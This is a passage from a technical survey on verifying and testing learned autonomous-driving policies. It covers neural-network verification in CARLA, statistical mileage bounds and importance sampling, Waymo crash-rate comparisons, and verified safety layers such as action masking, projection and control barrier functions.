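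On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering error was 0.69 times the limit in the fog that CARLA rendered, so the network would have passed a check of that condition alone. The error in fog was largest at s = 0.41, where it reached 1.01 times the limit. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60.

The car left its lane in both conditions at full strength, where its average error was within the limit. Something the average doesn't capture must have contributed, such as a large error in one place or the unfamiliar camera views after the car had drifted. Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane, but they have not yet driven it at those strengths.

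Blending a clear image with a foggy one doesn't reproduce thinner fog either, because fog dims light exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog lets through 74% of the light from 10 m away and 22% from 50 m. Fog of half the density lets through 86% and 47%, but averaging the clear and foggy images gives 87% and 61%. A failure at s = 0.41 may therefore not correspond to any real fog.

### Why a network that drove cleanly failed verification

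The mixed-trained network stayed in its lane on the arterial in fog and at night, and no single strength in either blend pushed its average error past the limit. However, the verifier allowed a different strength at each of the 133 positions it checked along the route. Fog could therefore be thick wherever that turned the steering left and thin wherever thick fog would have turned it right. The researchers found actual combinations that raised the average error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night, so a more precise verifier would not have certified the network either.

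CARLA renders the same fog along the whole road, so no test drive could have included these combinations. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to change every 14 m in exactly the way that most disturbs the steering. Requiring one fog strength for the whole route would have excluded patchy fog from the set, but brought the set closer to the test conditions.

Averaging along the route has the opposite fault, because it can hide a dangerous error. The researchers chose the average after finding that judging networks by their worst single frame rejected ones that drove well. Brief errors in opposite directions tend to cancel on the road, but the limit is based on an error that lasts 1.85 s, while the average covers the whole lap. A 3° steering error at two neighbouring positions, which are 1.6 s apart, could carry the car about 2.4 m sideways if it didn't correct its course. Those two errors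 would add only 0.045° to the average, about 5% of the limit.

The comparison with clear images also leaves out any error that the network makes in clear conditions. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 m from the lane centre in clear conditions, but the certificate allows the full 0.668 m margin for the effect of low sun, as if the car had started in the centre. The verifier certified the low-sun case, but the car used all of its margin there, to the nearest hundredth of a foot.

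The verdicts are also sensitive to T, because the limit depends on its square. The error of 1.01 at s = 0.41 would fall within the limit if T were 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s. At 1.5 s, a typical reaction time for human drivers, the two combinations that ruled out the mixed-trained network would give errors of only about 0.8 times the limit. The limit also depends on speed, and at 60 mph with the same T it would shrink from 0.84° to 0.09°.

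A certificate in this study is therefore a good predictor of whether the car will stay in its lane, but it does not prove that the car will. It proves only that, at the recorded positions, no blend of the two images changes the average steering by more than the stated amount. It does not cover views from between those positions or to the side of them.

Retraining didn't solve the problem with fog. The researchers trained another sixteen mixed-condition networks for the arterial, using two widths and eight random seeds, and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it. They attribute this to the road, since neither network size nor image resolution explained the difference from the highway.

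### How far this is from current driving models

The distance network and brake controller in the colour braking problem together have about 220,000 parameters. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only driving policy with 68 million, about 300 times as many, which is small by current standards. Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which extend a language model to take in images and output driving actions. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents one with 2 billion parameters that is small enough to run in the car and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory. The larger model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion, over 150,000 times as many as the braking system. It takes four frames from each of six cameras and returns 64 positions covering the next 6.4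 seconds and a written explanation.

A large number of parameters doesn't necessarily rule out a proof, as the results for the VGG16 image classifier showed. The computation is a bigger obstacle. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the steps in an earlier 11-billion-parameter model from the same family. One part encodes the images. A language model then writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which takes 78.5% of the computing time. Finally, a third network with 36 layers runs ten times to refine a trajectory.

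Each stage is hard to verify. A slight change in the image can alter one token, which then affects everything after it. If a set of images allowed two choices at each of 20 tokens, the verifier would have to consider about a million texts. The ten refinement steps then act like one very deep network. When Ghalan and colleagues compared networks with the same number of neurons, the deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider, and their networks had only five layers.

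The claim to prove is also harder to state. A verifier can check a steering angle against a fixed limit, but whether a trajectory is safe depends on the actual positions of the lane and the other vehicles, which the images don't specify. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that a certificate would have to cover errors in images, language and other sensor readings together, over a whole trajectory instead of a single frame.

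No published proof appears to cover the driving of an end-to-end or vision-language-action model of this size. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance while driving among the open problems for end-to-end systems. A developer could train a small network to imitate a large one and then verify the small one, as in the CARLA study, but the proof would apply to the car only if the small network drove it.

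The evidence about the large models comes from tests, and a model can do well on a test for the wrong reason. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark of vision-language-action models, measures how far a model's driving score falls when bad weather or other changes degrade the images. A small fall may mean that the model copes well, or that it hardly uses the camera. The benchmark therefore also replaces every image with plain grey and measures how much of its score the model loses. Before reinforcement learning, one model, NoRD, had small falls because it ignored the camera. Formal verification needs the same check. A network that ignored its camera would pass the CARLA study's steering test in any weather, because fog couldn't change its steering.

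## Measuring what cannot be proved

Without a proof, the evidence is a record of what the car did on the road or in simulation. A record with no failures limits the plausible failure rate, but showing that failures are rare takes an enormous number of miles.

### Miles without a failure

If a policy fails with probability p in each mile, independently of the other miles, it completes N miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This equals 5% when pN is ln 20, or about 3. A policy with a failure rate above 3/N would have less than a 5% chance of completing N miles without a failure, so if it does complete them, 3/N is an upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence. This "rule of three" also gave the 0.6% bound for Yan and Liu's 500 merges.

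The latest official US fatality rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, for the first half of 2026. It comes from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026), by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive 294 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10, which would lower the requirement to 273 million miles. Any death during the test raises the required mileage, as the table shows for the 2026 rate.

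| Deaths during the test | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 617 million |
| 4 | 9.2 | 897 million |

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, will need a billion miles before its effect on deaths is clear. Over that distance, a fleet could have at most four deaths and still be shown to be safer than the national average. A fleet half as deadly as that average would have about five deaths on average, and only a 42% chance of having four or fewer.

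The answer also depends on what the benchmark counts. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes off freeways in four areas where Waymo operates. It found 4,895 in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a two-car crash with one death involves two vehicles. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied. At the human rate, the expected number was 1.1, so cars only as safe as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none.

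### After a software update

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same for all N miles. A software update, a new city or the first snow can change it. Strictly, the mileage count starts again with each software version and each ODD.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026, Waymo reported about 263 million for the same areas, an increase of roughly 3.5 million a week. If one software version ran on that whole fleet for six weeks, it would drive 21 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, its fatality rate could still be as high as 14 per 100 million miles. Injury crashes are common enough to check each version. Six weeks would bring about 14 injury crashes at the fleet's average rate, compared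 with 80 at the human benchmark rate that Waymo uses.

Waymo pools data from all its versions because smaller groups give weaker statistics. The pooled rate is an average over past versions, weighted by their miles, and the next version could be worse. Waymo says it assesses each release separately before deployment, and that the crash record serves as a later check on this process. The record therefore supports confidence in the next version only by supporting confidence in Waymo's process for approving releases.

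Evidence about the policy itself can carry over if an update leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. Suppose a version has driven 100 million miles without a failure, and an update affects only left turns across traffic, which occur once every 10 miles. The old record still supports a limit of 3 failures per 100 million miles for all other driving. The new version needs to make 10 million of these left turns without a failure to support the same limit for turns. Together, the two limits give an overall limit of 6 failures per 100 million miles, with at least 90% confidence.

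This works only if the engineer can show that nothing else changed. Alternatively, the engineer can discount the old miles, for example by counting each as a quarter of a new one. But that fraction is a judgement, and after a bad update the old miles may be worth nothing.

### Fewer miles through chosen situations

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers can save effort by testing only the difficult situations. Suppose other cars cut in once every 10,000 miles. Simulating 300,000 cut-ins without a collision bounds the collision rate at 1 in 100,000 cut-ins, or one per billion miles. Reaching this bound on the road would take 3 billion miles. The shortcut works only if the simulated cut-ins are representative, the estimate of how often they occur is correct and the simulator is realistic. The result also does not cover situations that engineers did not test.

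Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each run. A run's weight is the probability of its conditions on real roads divided by their probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one cut-in out of 100,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The crash rate is then one in a million cut-ins. Estimating it to within about 10% (one standard error) takes 100 million ordinary simulations. If the test instead includes hard braking in half the runs, each hard-braking run gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 to correct for the oversampling, and about 1,900 runs give the same precision.

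Importance sampling can miss failures that the designer didn't expect. Suppose the policy also crashes in one in a million cut-ins with gentle braking because it mistakes a shadow for a lane line, and this doubles the true crash rate. The test has only about 950 gentle runs, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing this failure. If it does, the estimate will be half the true value, and its standard error won't reflect the missed crashes. Importance sampling can therefore reduce the number of test runs most where engineers already understand how the policy fails, which is harder to understand with a learned policy.

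### Searching for failures

Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes two common forms. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the conditions that the model predicts will come closest to breaking a rule. A genetic algorithm keeps the most dangerous test cases, then combines and alters them to produce new ones. Both methods can treat the policy and the simulator as black boxes. Statistical model checking estimates a failure probability from random runs. It can also treat the policy as a black box, but the version in the review needs a formal, executable model of the driving task.

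A failure found by search is a real failure, at least in the simulator. A search that finds none doesn't put a bound on the failure rate, because its cases aren't sampled at random and may be concentrated in the wrong region.

*ROVER*, by Sakano and colleagues, checks recorded runs against temporal-logic rules and summarises a policy's robustness values by their total, their lowest value, and the average over the runs that broke the rule. Suppose 95 runs have a margin of +2, four have −0.5 and one has −6. The total is well above zero at +182, but the worst violation is far below the average violation of −1.6. By the paper's criteria, rare cases need a closer look when this pattern appears, but *ROVER* does not deliberately sample them. Its racing-game experiment used 100 runs, and even if all 100 had followed a rule, the policy could still break it 3% of the time.

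### QuantiVA: a small network as a stand-in

In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine random sampling with a proof about a small network. They tested Interfuser, a driving system that then led the public ranking for the CARLA simulator, in five types of traffic scene. Each scene has up to 12 settings. Eight describe the weather, and the rest include the other road user's speed and starting distance. For each combination of settings, the simulator returns the smallest distance between the car and another road user during the run. The car passes if that distance is at least 0.2 m.

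The method has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, to predict the smallest distance from the settings.
2. Run Interfuser with randomly chosen settings and record the surrogate's largest error, λ.
3. Use a network verifier to check whether the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.2 m for every combination of settings.
4. If the check fails, add training runs, especially where the surrogate was inaccurate, and try again. If it keeps failing, split the range of the most influential setting in half and treat each half separately.

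For an error rate ε and a confidence of 1 − η, step 2 needs at least (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1) runs. Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which gives 1,582 runs. With 99.9% confidence, the surrogate's error exceeds λ for at most 1% of settings. If step 3 succeeds, Interfuser also fails for at most 1% of settings.

| Scene | First location | Second location |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | No failures sampled, surrogate check passed for some settings | Surrogate check passed for all settings |
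| Following a pedestrian | No failures sampled, surrogate check passed for some settings | Surrogate check passed for all settings |
| Car cuts in | Failures | Failures |
| Pedestrian crosses | Failures | No failures sampled |
| Other car runs a red light | Failures | Not tested |

Li and colleagues treat a passed surrogate check as much stronger evidence than a sample without failures. However, both give the same 1% bound on the probability of failure, and about 690 random runs without a failure would have been enough to establish it. The surrogate also maps where the margins are small.

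A 1% failure rate would also be far too high for a common situation. If a car ahead braked hard once every 1,000 miles, failing 1% of the time would mean 10 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about four police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles. The 1% also refers to settings drawn from the chosen ranges, which may not match real traffic. In the braking scene, for instance, the car ahead travels at only 2 to 2.5 m/s.

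The surrogate's errors were useful in themselves. In one braking scene λ was 8.21 m, which suggested that Interfuser was behaving erratically. It was stopping for distant red lights because it couldn't judge how far away the junction was. Elsewhere it braked for a red light that didn't exist and stopped repeatedly for the same line. A search for collisions would probably miss these faults, because a stopped car rarely hits anything.

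Each case took an average of 390 hours of sampling in simulation, while training, verifying and explaining the surrogate took about four minutes.

Li and colleagues then ran an accelerated test on the four braking and pedestrian-following cases. A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 had up to 14 days to search for the smallest distance. It kept the most dangerous 10% of cases from each generation and altered settings with a probability of 0.2.

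| Case | Runs | Smallest distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, first location | 4,140 | 1.97 m | 0 |
| Braking, second location | 4,590 | 1.87 m | 0 |
| Following a pedestrian, first location | 3,150 | 0.02 m | 6 |
| Following a pedestrian, second location | 6,480 | 2.48 m | 0 |

The six failures are compatible with the 1% bound, and none occurred in settings where the surrogate check had passed. The researchers infer that the true failure rate there is below 6 in 3,150, since the search favours dangerous cases. This is plausible, but a search concentrated on one region could have missed a larger group of failures elsewhere.

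### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a model's next error without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose engineers record the error in a forecast of another car's position on each of 99 drives, and the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 1.2 m. A planner can allow for this error by keeping an extra 1.2 m from the other car.

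The 95% is an average over all drives. If 90% of drives are on straight roads and the bound holds in 99% of them, it could hold in only 59% of the remaining drives, which go through junctions. The bound also applies to only one error per drive. For a whole trajectory, the engineers should record the largest error along it, because ten separate 95% bounds guarantee only a 50% chance that all ten hold.

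A change in conditions breaks the argument about ranks. Suppose the 99 drives were in dry weather and rain doubles every error. The 1.2 m bound then holds only when the dry error would have been at most 0.6 m, which might be 60% of the time. If the engineers know how the frequency of each condition has changed, they can reweight the old errors to restore the guarantee. They can't do this for conditions missing from the old data. The policy can cause such a change itself, since other drivers will react differently to a car that starts to leave smaller gaps.

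Very high confidence also takes a lot of data. A bound that holds in all but one drive in a million needs at least 999,999 recorded drives.

### The record of driverless fleets

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The human benchmark is based on police-reported crashes and mileage in the same cities, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

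| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row rests on only three Waymo crashes. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes.

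| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo hit a car from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the figure for cyclists is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a large increase. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which crashes people would report is subjective.

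The choice of benchmark affects the result more than statistical error does. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, which raises its rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in these injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76%. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, their figures give a reduction of only 35%.

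Another objection is that driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes that caused an injury. It was 28% for all driverless cars, 44% for driverless cars with passengers and 66% for human drivers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell about as much as crashes that caused an injury.

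The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A July 2026 report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans instead used New York's professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* warns that robotaxis may have serious crashes more often than these drivers, and Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* gives the report's estimate as 1.5 times the drivers' rate. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that a third of the case comes from one crash in San Francisco. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, killing someone in one of them, and that car bumped an empty Waymo.

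If the estimate is based on three crashes, as that fraction suggests, its 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 0.3 to 4.4. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York. It is therefore weak evidence that Waymo is more dangerous than professional drivers, although it is reasonable to compare the two.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer human-driven cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

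Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. These results can't show that another company's cars are safe, because a share can fall when other crashes become more common, and 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's even under the broader definition.

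### Where a planner's structure still helps

Crash counts, random sampling, black-box search and conformal bounds use only what the car does, so they work the same way for planned and learned policies. Knowing how a policy makes decisions can still reduce the testing needed. Li and colleagues found with a surrogate that Interfuser was behaving oddly, but they had to examine Interfuser's intermediate outputs to find out why.

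A tester can use a planner's assumptions to decide where to look for failures. PDM-Closed, for example, assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction, so a tester can start with vehicles that brake or turn just after the car commits to a manoeuvre, and use importance sampling to test those cases more often. With a learned policy, the tester usually has to find such weaknesses by experiment.

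The structure can also rule out some failures. An engineer can confirm from PDM-Closed's code that it always brakes hard when it forecasts a crash within two seconds. With a network, even a million test drives without a failure to brake would show only that such failures are rare.

The same applies after an update. If a developer removes the fastest candidate trajectory from a planner that scores each candidate separately, the decision can change only in scenes where the planner would have chosen that candidate. The old test results still apply to all other scenes. After retraining a network, an engineer can replay recorded scenes to see where its actions changed, but the replay gives no bound on how much they changed in unrecorded scenes.

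## Putting a verified safety layer around a learned policy

A simple rule like PDM-Closed's emergency braking can also stand between a neural network and the car's controls. The network proposes an action, a small program checks it, and a fallback acts if the check fails. Only the check and the fallback need a proof, so the network can have billions of parameters and can be updated without a new proof.

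The safety proof uses the same kind of induction as for planners. The safety layer allows an action only if every state the action could lead to meets the specification and has another allowed action, so the car always has a safe action available, whatever the network proposes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods that work this way into masking, replacement and projection.

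### Three ways to change an action

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. Both can brake at 5 m/s², and the car ahead may do so at any moment. The policy in the following car chooses an acceleration a once a second. By the envelope from the highway study, the car can hold a for a second and still stop in time if the gap exceeds

(1 + a/5)(20 + a/2) metres.

With a gap of 30 m, every acceleration up to about 2.1 m/s² passes. The network proposes 4 m/s², which would need 39.6 m.

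| Method | What the car does instead |
|---|---|
| Masking | The network's preferred choice among the options that pass |
| Replacement by a fallback | Brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Any acceleration from −5 to 2.1 m/s² |
| Projection | Accelerates at 2.1 m/s², the nearest value that passes |

Masking is easiest with a short list of options. If the network gives a 60% probability to accelerating at 4 m/s², 30% to holding speed and 10% to full braking, the mask removes the first option and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. With a continuous range of accelerations, the layer must compute the whole safe range. Krasowski and colleagues scale the network's output range to fit inside the safe one, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, that leaves −2.1 to 2.1 m/s², so the network can no longer brake hard. At a gap of 15 m, only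 braking passes the safety check, so no safe range centred on zero exists.

Replacement is the simplest method to build because it needs only one action known to be safe. But that action can be very different from the one the policy proposed. Here the car brakes fully when it could have kept its speed.

Projection changes the proposal as little as possible, but it uses up the whole safety margin. If the car accelerates at 2.1 m/s², the layer will make it slow down slightly a second later if the car ahead keeps its speed, and full braking will be the only safe action left if the car ahead brakes fully. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point somewhat inside the safe set.

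### Control barrier functions

Projection means solving an optimisation problem in every cycle, and a control barrier function can keep that problem small. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the car is safe. (The barrier certificates described earlier use the opposite sign.) The filter chooses the acceleration a that solves

minimise (a − a_network)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh.

The constant κ sets how fast the car may use up its margin h. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, and h never becomes negative.

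For the two cars, let h be the gap minus the difference between their stopping distances. Allowing for full braking by the car ahead, the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(κh/v − 1).

With h = 30 m, v = 20 m/s and κ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 2.5 m/s², so the filter reduces the proposed acceleration from 4 to 2.5 m/s². With κ = 0.8 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s². When h reaches zero, the condition requires braking at 5 m/s², which the car can always do.

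The limit of 2.5 m/s² is higher than the earlier 2.1 because the condition assumes the filter adjusts the acceleration continuously. A car that held 2.5 m/s² for a full second would need a gap of 31.9 m, but it has only 30 m.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) list several drawbacks of this approach in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*. A suitable h is hard to find when obstacles move, and many candidates exclude a large number of safe states. Measurement errors and limits on braking and steering are awkward to include. The problem is also no longer easy to solve if the action enters the equations of motion nonlinearly. Their method instead computes a reachable set for all available actions at once, keeping track of which action leads where. The layer then discards the actions that could lead to an obstacle and projects the policy's action onto the rest.

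### Monitors derived from a proof

A hand-written check may differ slightly from what the proof requires. ModelPlex, a method that Prebet and colleagues used in the highway study, avoids this by deriving the check from a proved control envelope. The check is a formula that compares the values before and after the controller runs.

For the toy car that approaches a wall, the formula requires the controller to leave the position p unchanged, reset the clock to zero, and choose a velocity v with p + Tv > 0. The proof relies even on the first two conditions, which a software bug could break. If the formula is true each time the controller runs, the controller is staying within the envelope and the safety proof applies.

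This monitor can't detect errors in the model itself. A second one, the model monitor, compares the observed motion with the model's equations. If the car ahead brakes harder than the model allows, the model monitor can detect that the guarantee no longer holds, but only after the car has done so.

### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, neither of which is a driving task. Every method used the same set of safe states, and they trained each combination of method and learning algorithm with ten random seeds. No policy with a safety layer left the safe set during or after training, which is consistent with the proof.

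On the pendulum, most variants ended up with nearly the same reward. They differed more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward over 30 test flights for three of the five algorithms (closer to zero is better), with the share of actions that the layer changed in brackets. TD3 is an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

| Algorithm | No layer | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
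|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |

Masking has no comparable percentage, because the benchmark measured the size of its safe action set instead of counting changes.

Replacement earned the most reward during training when averaged over all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it. The results in the table only partly support this recommendation, since masking did best with TD3 and projection did best with continuous PPO. Projection also needed a fallback because small rounding errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution.

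Discrete PPO without a layer did as well as any protected version and had no violations in its 30 flights. The other two unprotected policies had violation rates of about 95%. Adding a layer greatly improved the reward for those two policies but did not improve it for discrete PPO.

Results also depend on whether the training data contain the action that the network proposed or the one that the layer carried out, and on whether the designer adds a penalty for each correction. With continuous PPO and random replacement, recording the proposals gave a reward of −0.39. Adding a penalty improved this to −0.28 and cut the corrections from 23% to 10% of actions. Recording the replacements gave −0.43, and the layer still had to correct 86% of actions after training. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, but the replacements come from the safety layer.

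### What happens to convergence

If a safety layer's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action, we can treat the layer as part of the environment. The proposals are then the actions of a new Markov decision process, in which an unsafe proposal has the transitions and rewards of its replacement. Value iteration converges for this process, and so does tabular Q-learning, under the same conditions as before, if the table records the proposals. With masking, the maximum in the Q-learning update runs over only the allowed actions.

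The resulting policy is the best one for the car with its safety layer, but it may be worse than the best safe policy because the layer's check can reject safe actions. If the layer falls back on the rest of an old plan, the next state also depends on that plan, so the plan has to be part of the state for the process to remain Markov.

Policy gradients are harder to combine with projection. In the projection example, every proposal above 2.1 m/s² leads to the same acceleration and return, so training can settle on proposals that the layer always has to correct. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad argue that the gradient must take the projection into account. Krasowski and colleagues, who cite this work, consider it an open question whether this is necessary in practice or a penalty is enough.

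Adding a safety layer doesn't automatically preserve closed-loop stability, because a Lyapunov proof for the network's own actions doesn't cover the steps on which the layer changes them.

In experiments, a safety layer has usually not slowed training. On a planar quadrotor, Kochdumper and colleagues' policy converged after 400,000 steps both with and without the layer. A third policy, trained with only a penalty for violations, took 2 million steps and still broke the constraints after training. Adding the layer only after training also kept the quadrotor safe, but the policy trained with the layer flew more smoothly.

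Faster training doesn't show that an action mask makes a car safer. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used a mask to limit how far a simulated car could change its steering in one step, which roughly halved the training time. The mask depends on the current steering angle and doesn't check for other cars.

### Certified tracking of generated plans

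A generative motion planner produces whole trajectories. One common kind, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Such planners are far too large for current verifiers, so Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, verify a second, very small network that follows the plans:

1. The planner generates a trajectory.
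2. A tracking network, usually with two layers of eight neurons, steers the vehicle along it.
3. A verifier computes the reachable set of the vehicle and the tracking network together, for every starting state in a small region and every disturbance up to a limit.
4. If the set avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal, the trajectory goes into a library.

In use, the planner generates a new trajectory and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library. The vehicle is guaranteed to avoid the obstacles and reach its goal from any starting state in the certified region. This guarantee covers 100 time steps, which is 5 or 10 seconds in the simulations, and depends on the equations of motion, the disturbance limit and the obstacle positions being correct.

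The tracking network has to be small because verifiers compute looser bounds for larger networks. Larger networks followed the trajectories more accurately, so the true reachable set shrank, but the computed set grew. For a planning network with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

Nath and colleagues compared their method with a neural barrier filter, in which a trained network serves as the control barrier function. Only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs with the filter were safe, whereas their method certified every run from the same starting region. The network was trained to satisfy the barrier conditions only at sampled states, and nobody had verified the states in between. The result is evidence against unverified barrier functions, but not against a proved one such as the h for the two cars.

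The tracking network accounts for part of the improvement over the raw planners. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, 78.5% were safe when the vehicle carried them out directly and 94.4% when the tracking network followed them. Choosing only certified plans raised the safe share to 100%.

These tests all used stationary obstacles rather than traffic. Computing one reachable set took one to two minutes for the simpler vehicles and 36 minutes for a quadcopter with twelve state variables. Checking stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds, so a car could in principle check its library against predicted traffic. But the space that another car might occupy grows so quickly that few stored trajectories would stay clear of it for long.

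### Errors in perception and traffic assumptions

The layer relies on the state measured by the sensors. If the measured gap of 30 m in the example could be wrong by 2 m, the layer has to use 28 m instead, and the highest acceleration it allows falls from 2.1 to 1.7 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the perception system also needs to be verified, to show that its errors stay within the assumed limit.

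Kochdumper and colleagues estimated the error limits for a small racing car from recorded drives and built them into the reachable sets. The car hit an obstacle without the safety layer, but drove past it and reached the goal when the layer was used. The limits cover only errors no larger than those in the recordings.

At 20 m/s, a car travels 0.9 m during a safety check that takes 0.043 seconds. The safety layer can allow for this by starting its prediction from where the car will be when the check ends. If the check overruns, the car keeps to its previous safe plan.

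Some safety layers forecast what other cars will do instead of assuming the worst case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained policies to turn at a junction without signs, using a mask to block unsafe actions. The mask predicts that other cars will keep their speed, adds a margin for error, and stops the car from starting a turn if its path might overlap with theirs. Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions over the 20,000 simulated turns used to train each network.

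Their guarantee is much weaker than you would expect from that record. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a standard inequality limits the chance that a car strays more than three standard deviations in the dangerous direction to at most 5.6%. In their example, assuming that drivers also try to avoid a collision lowers this bound to about 0.9% for each car. The real risk may be far smaller, but the model doesn't cover a driver who deliberately accelerates into the gap.

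### Frequent intervention

A safety layer that keeps overriding the policy can make the driving worse, as the repeated hard braking before the crest showed. Krasowski and colleagues found that policies with fewer corrections often earned more reward, though this is partly because bad policies need more correction.

The best evidence that intervention by a safety layer need not harm driving comes from Kochdumper and colleagues, who trained a policy without the layer and then tested it on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

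| | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 10 | 1,907 |
| With the layer | 0 | 1,925 |

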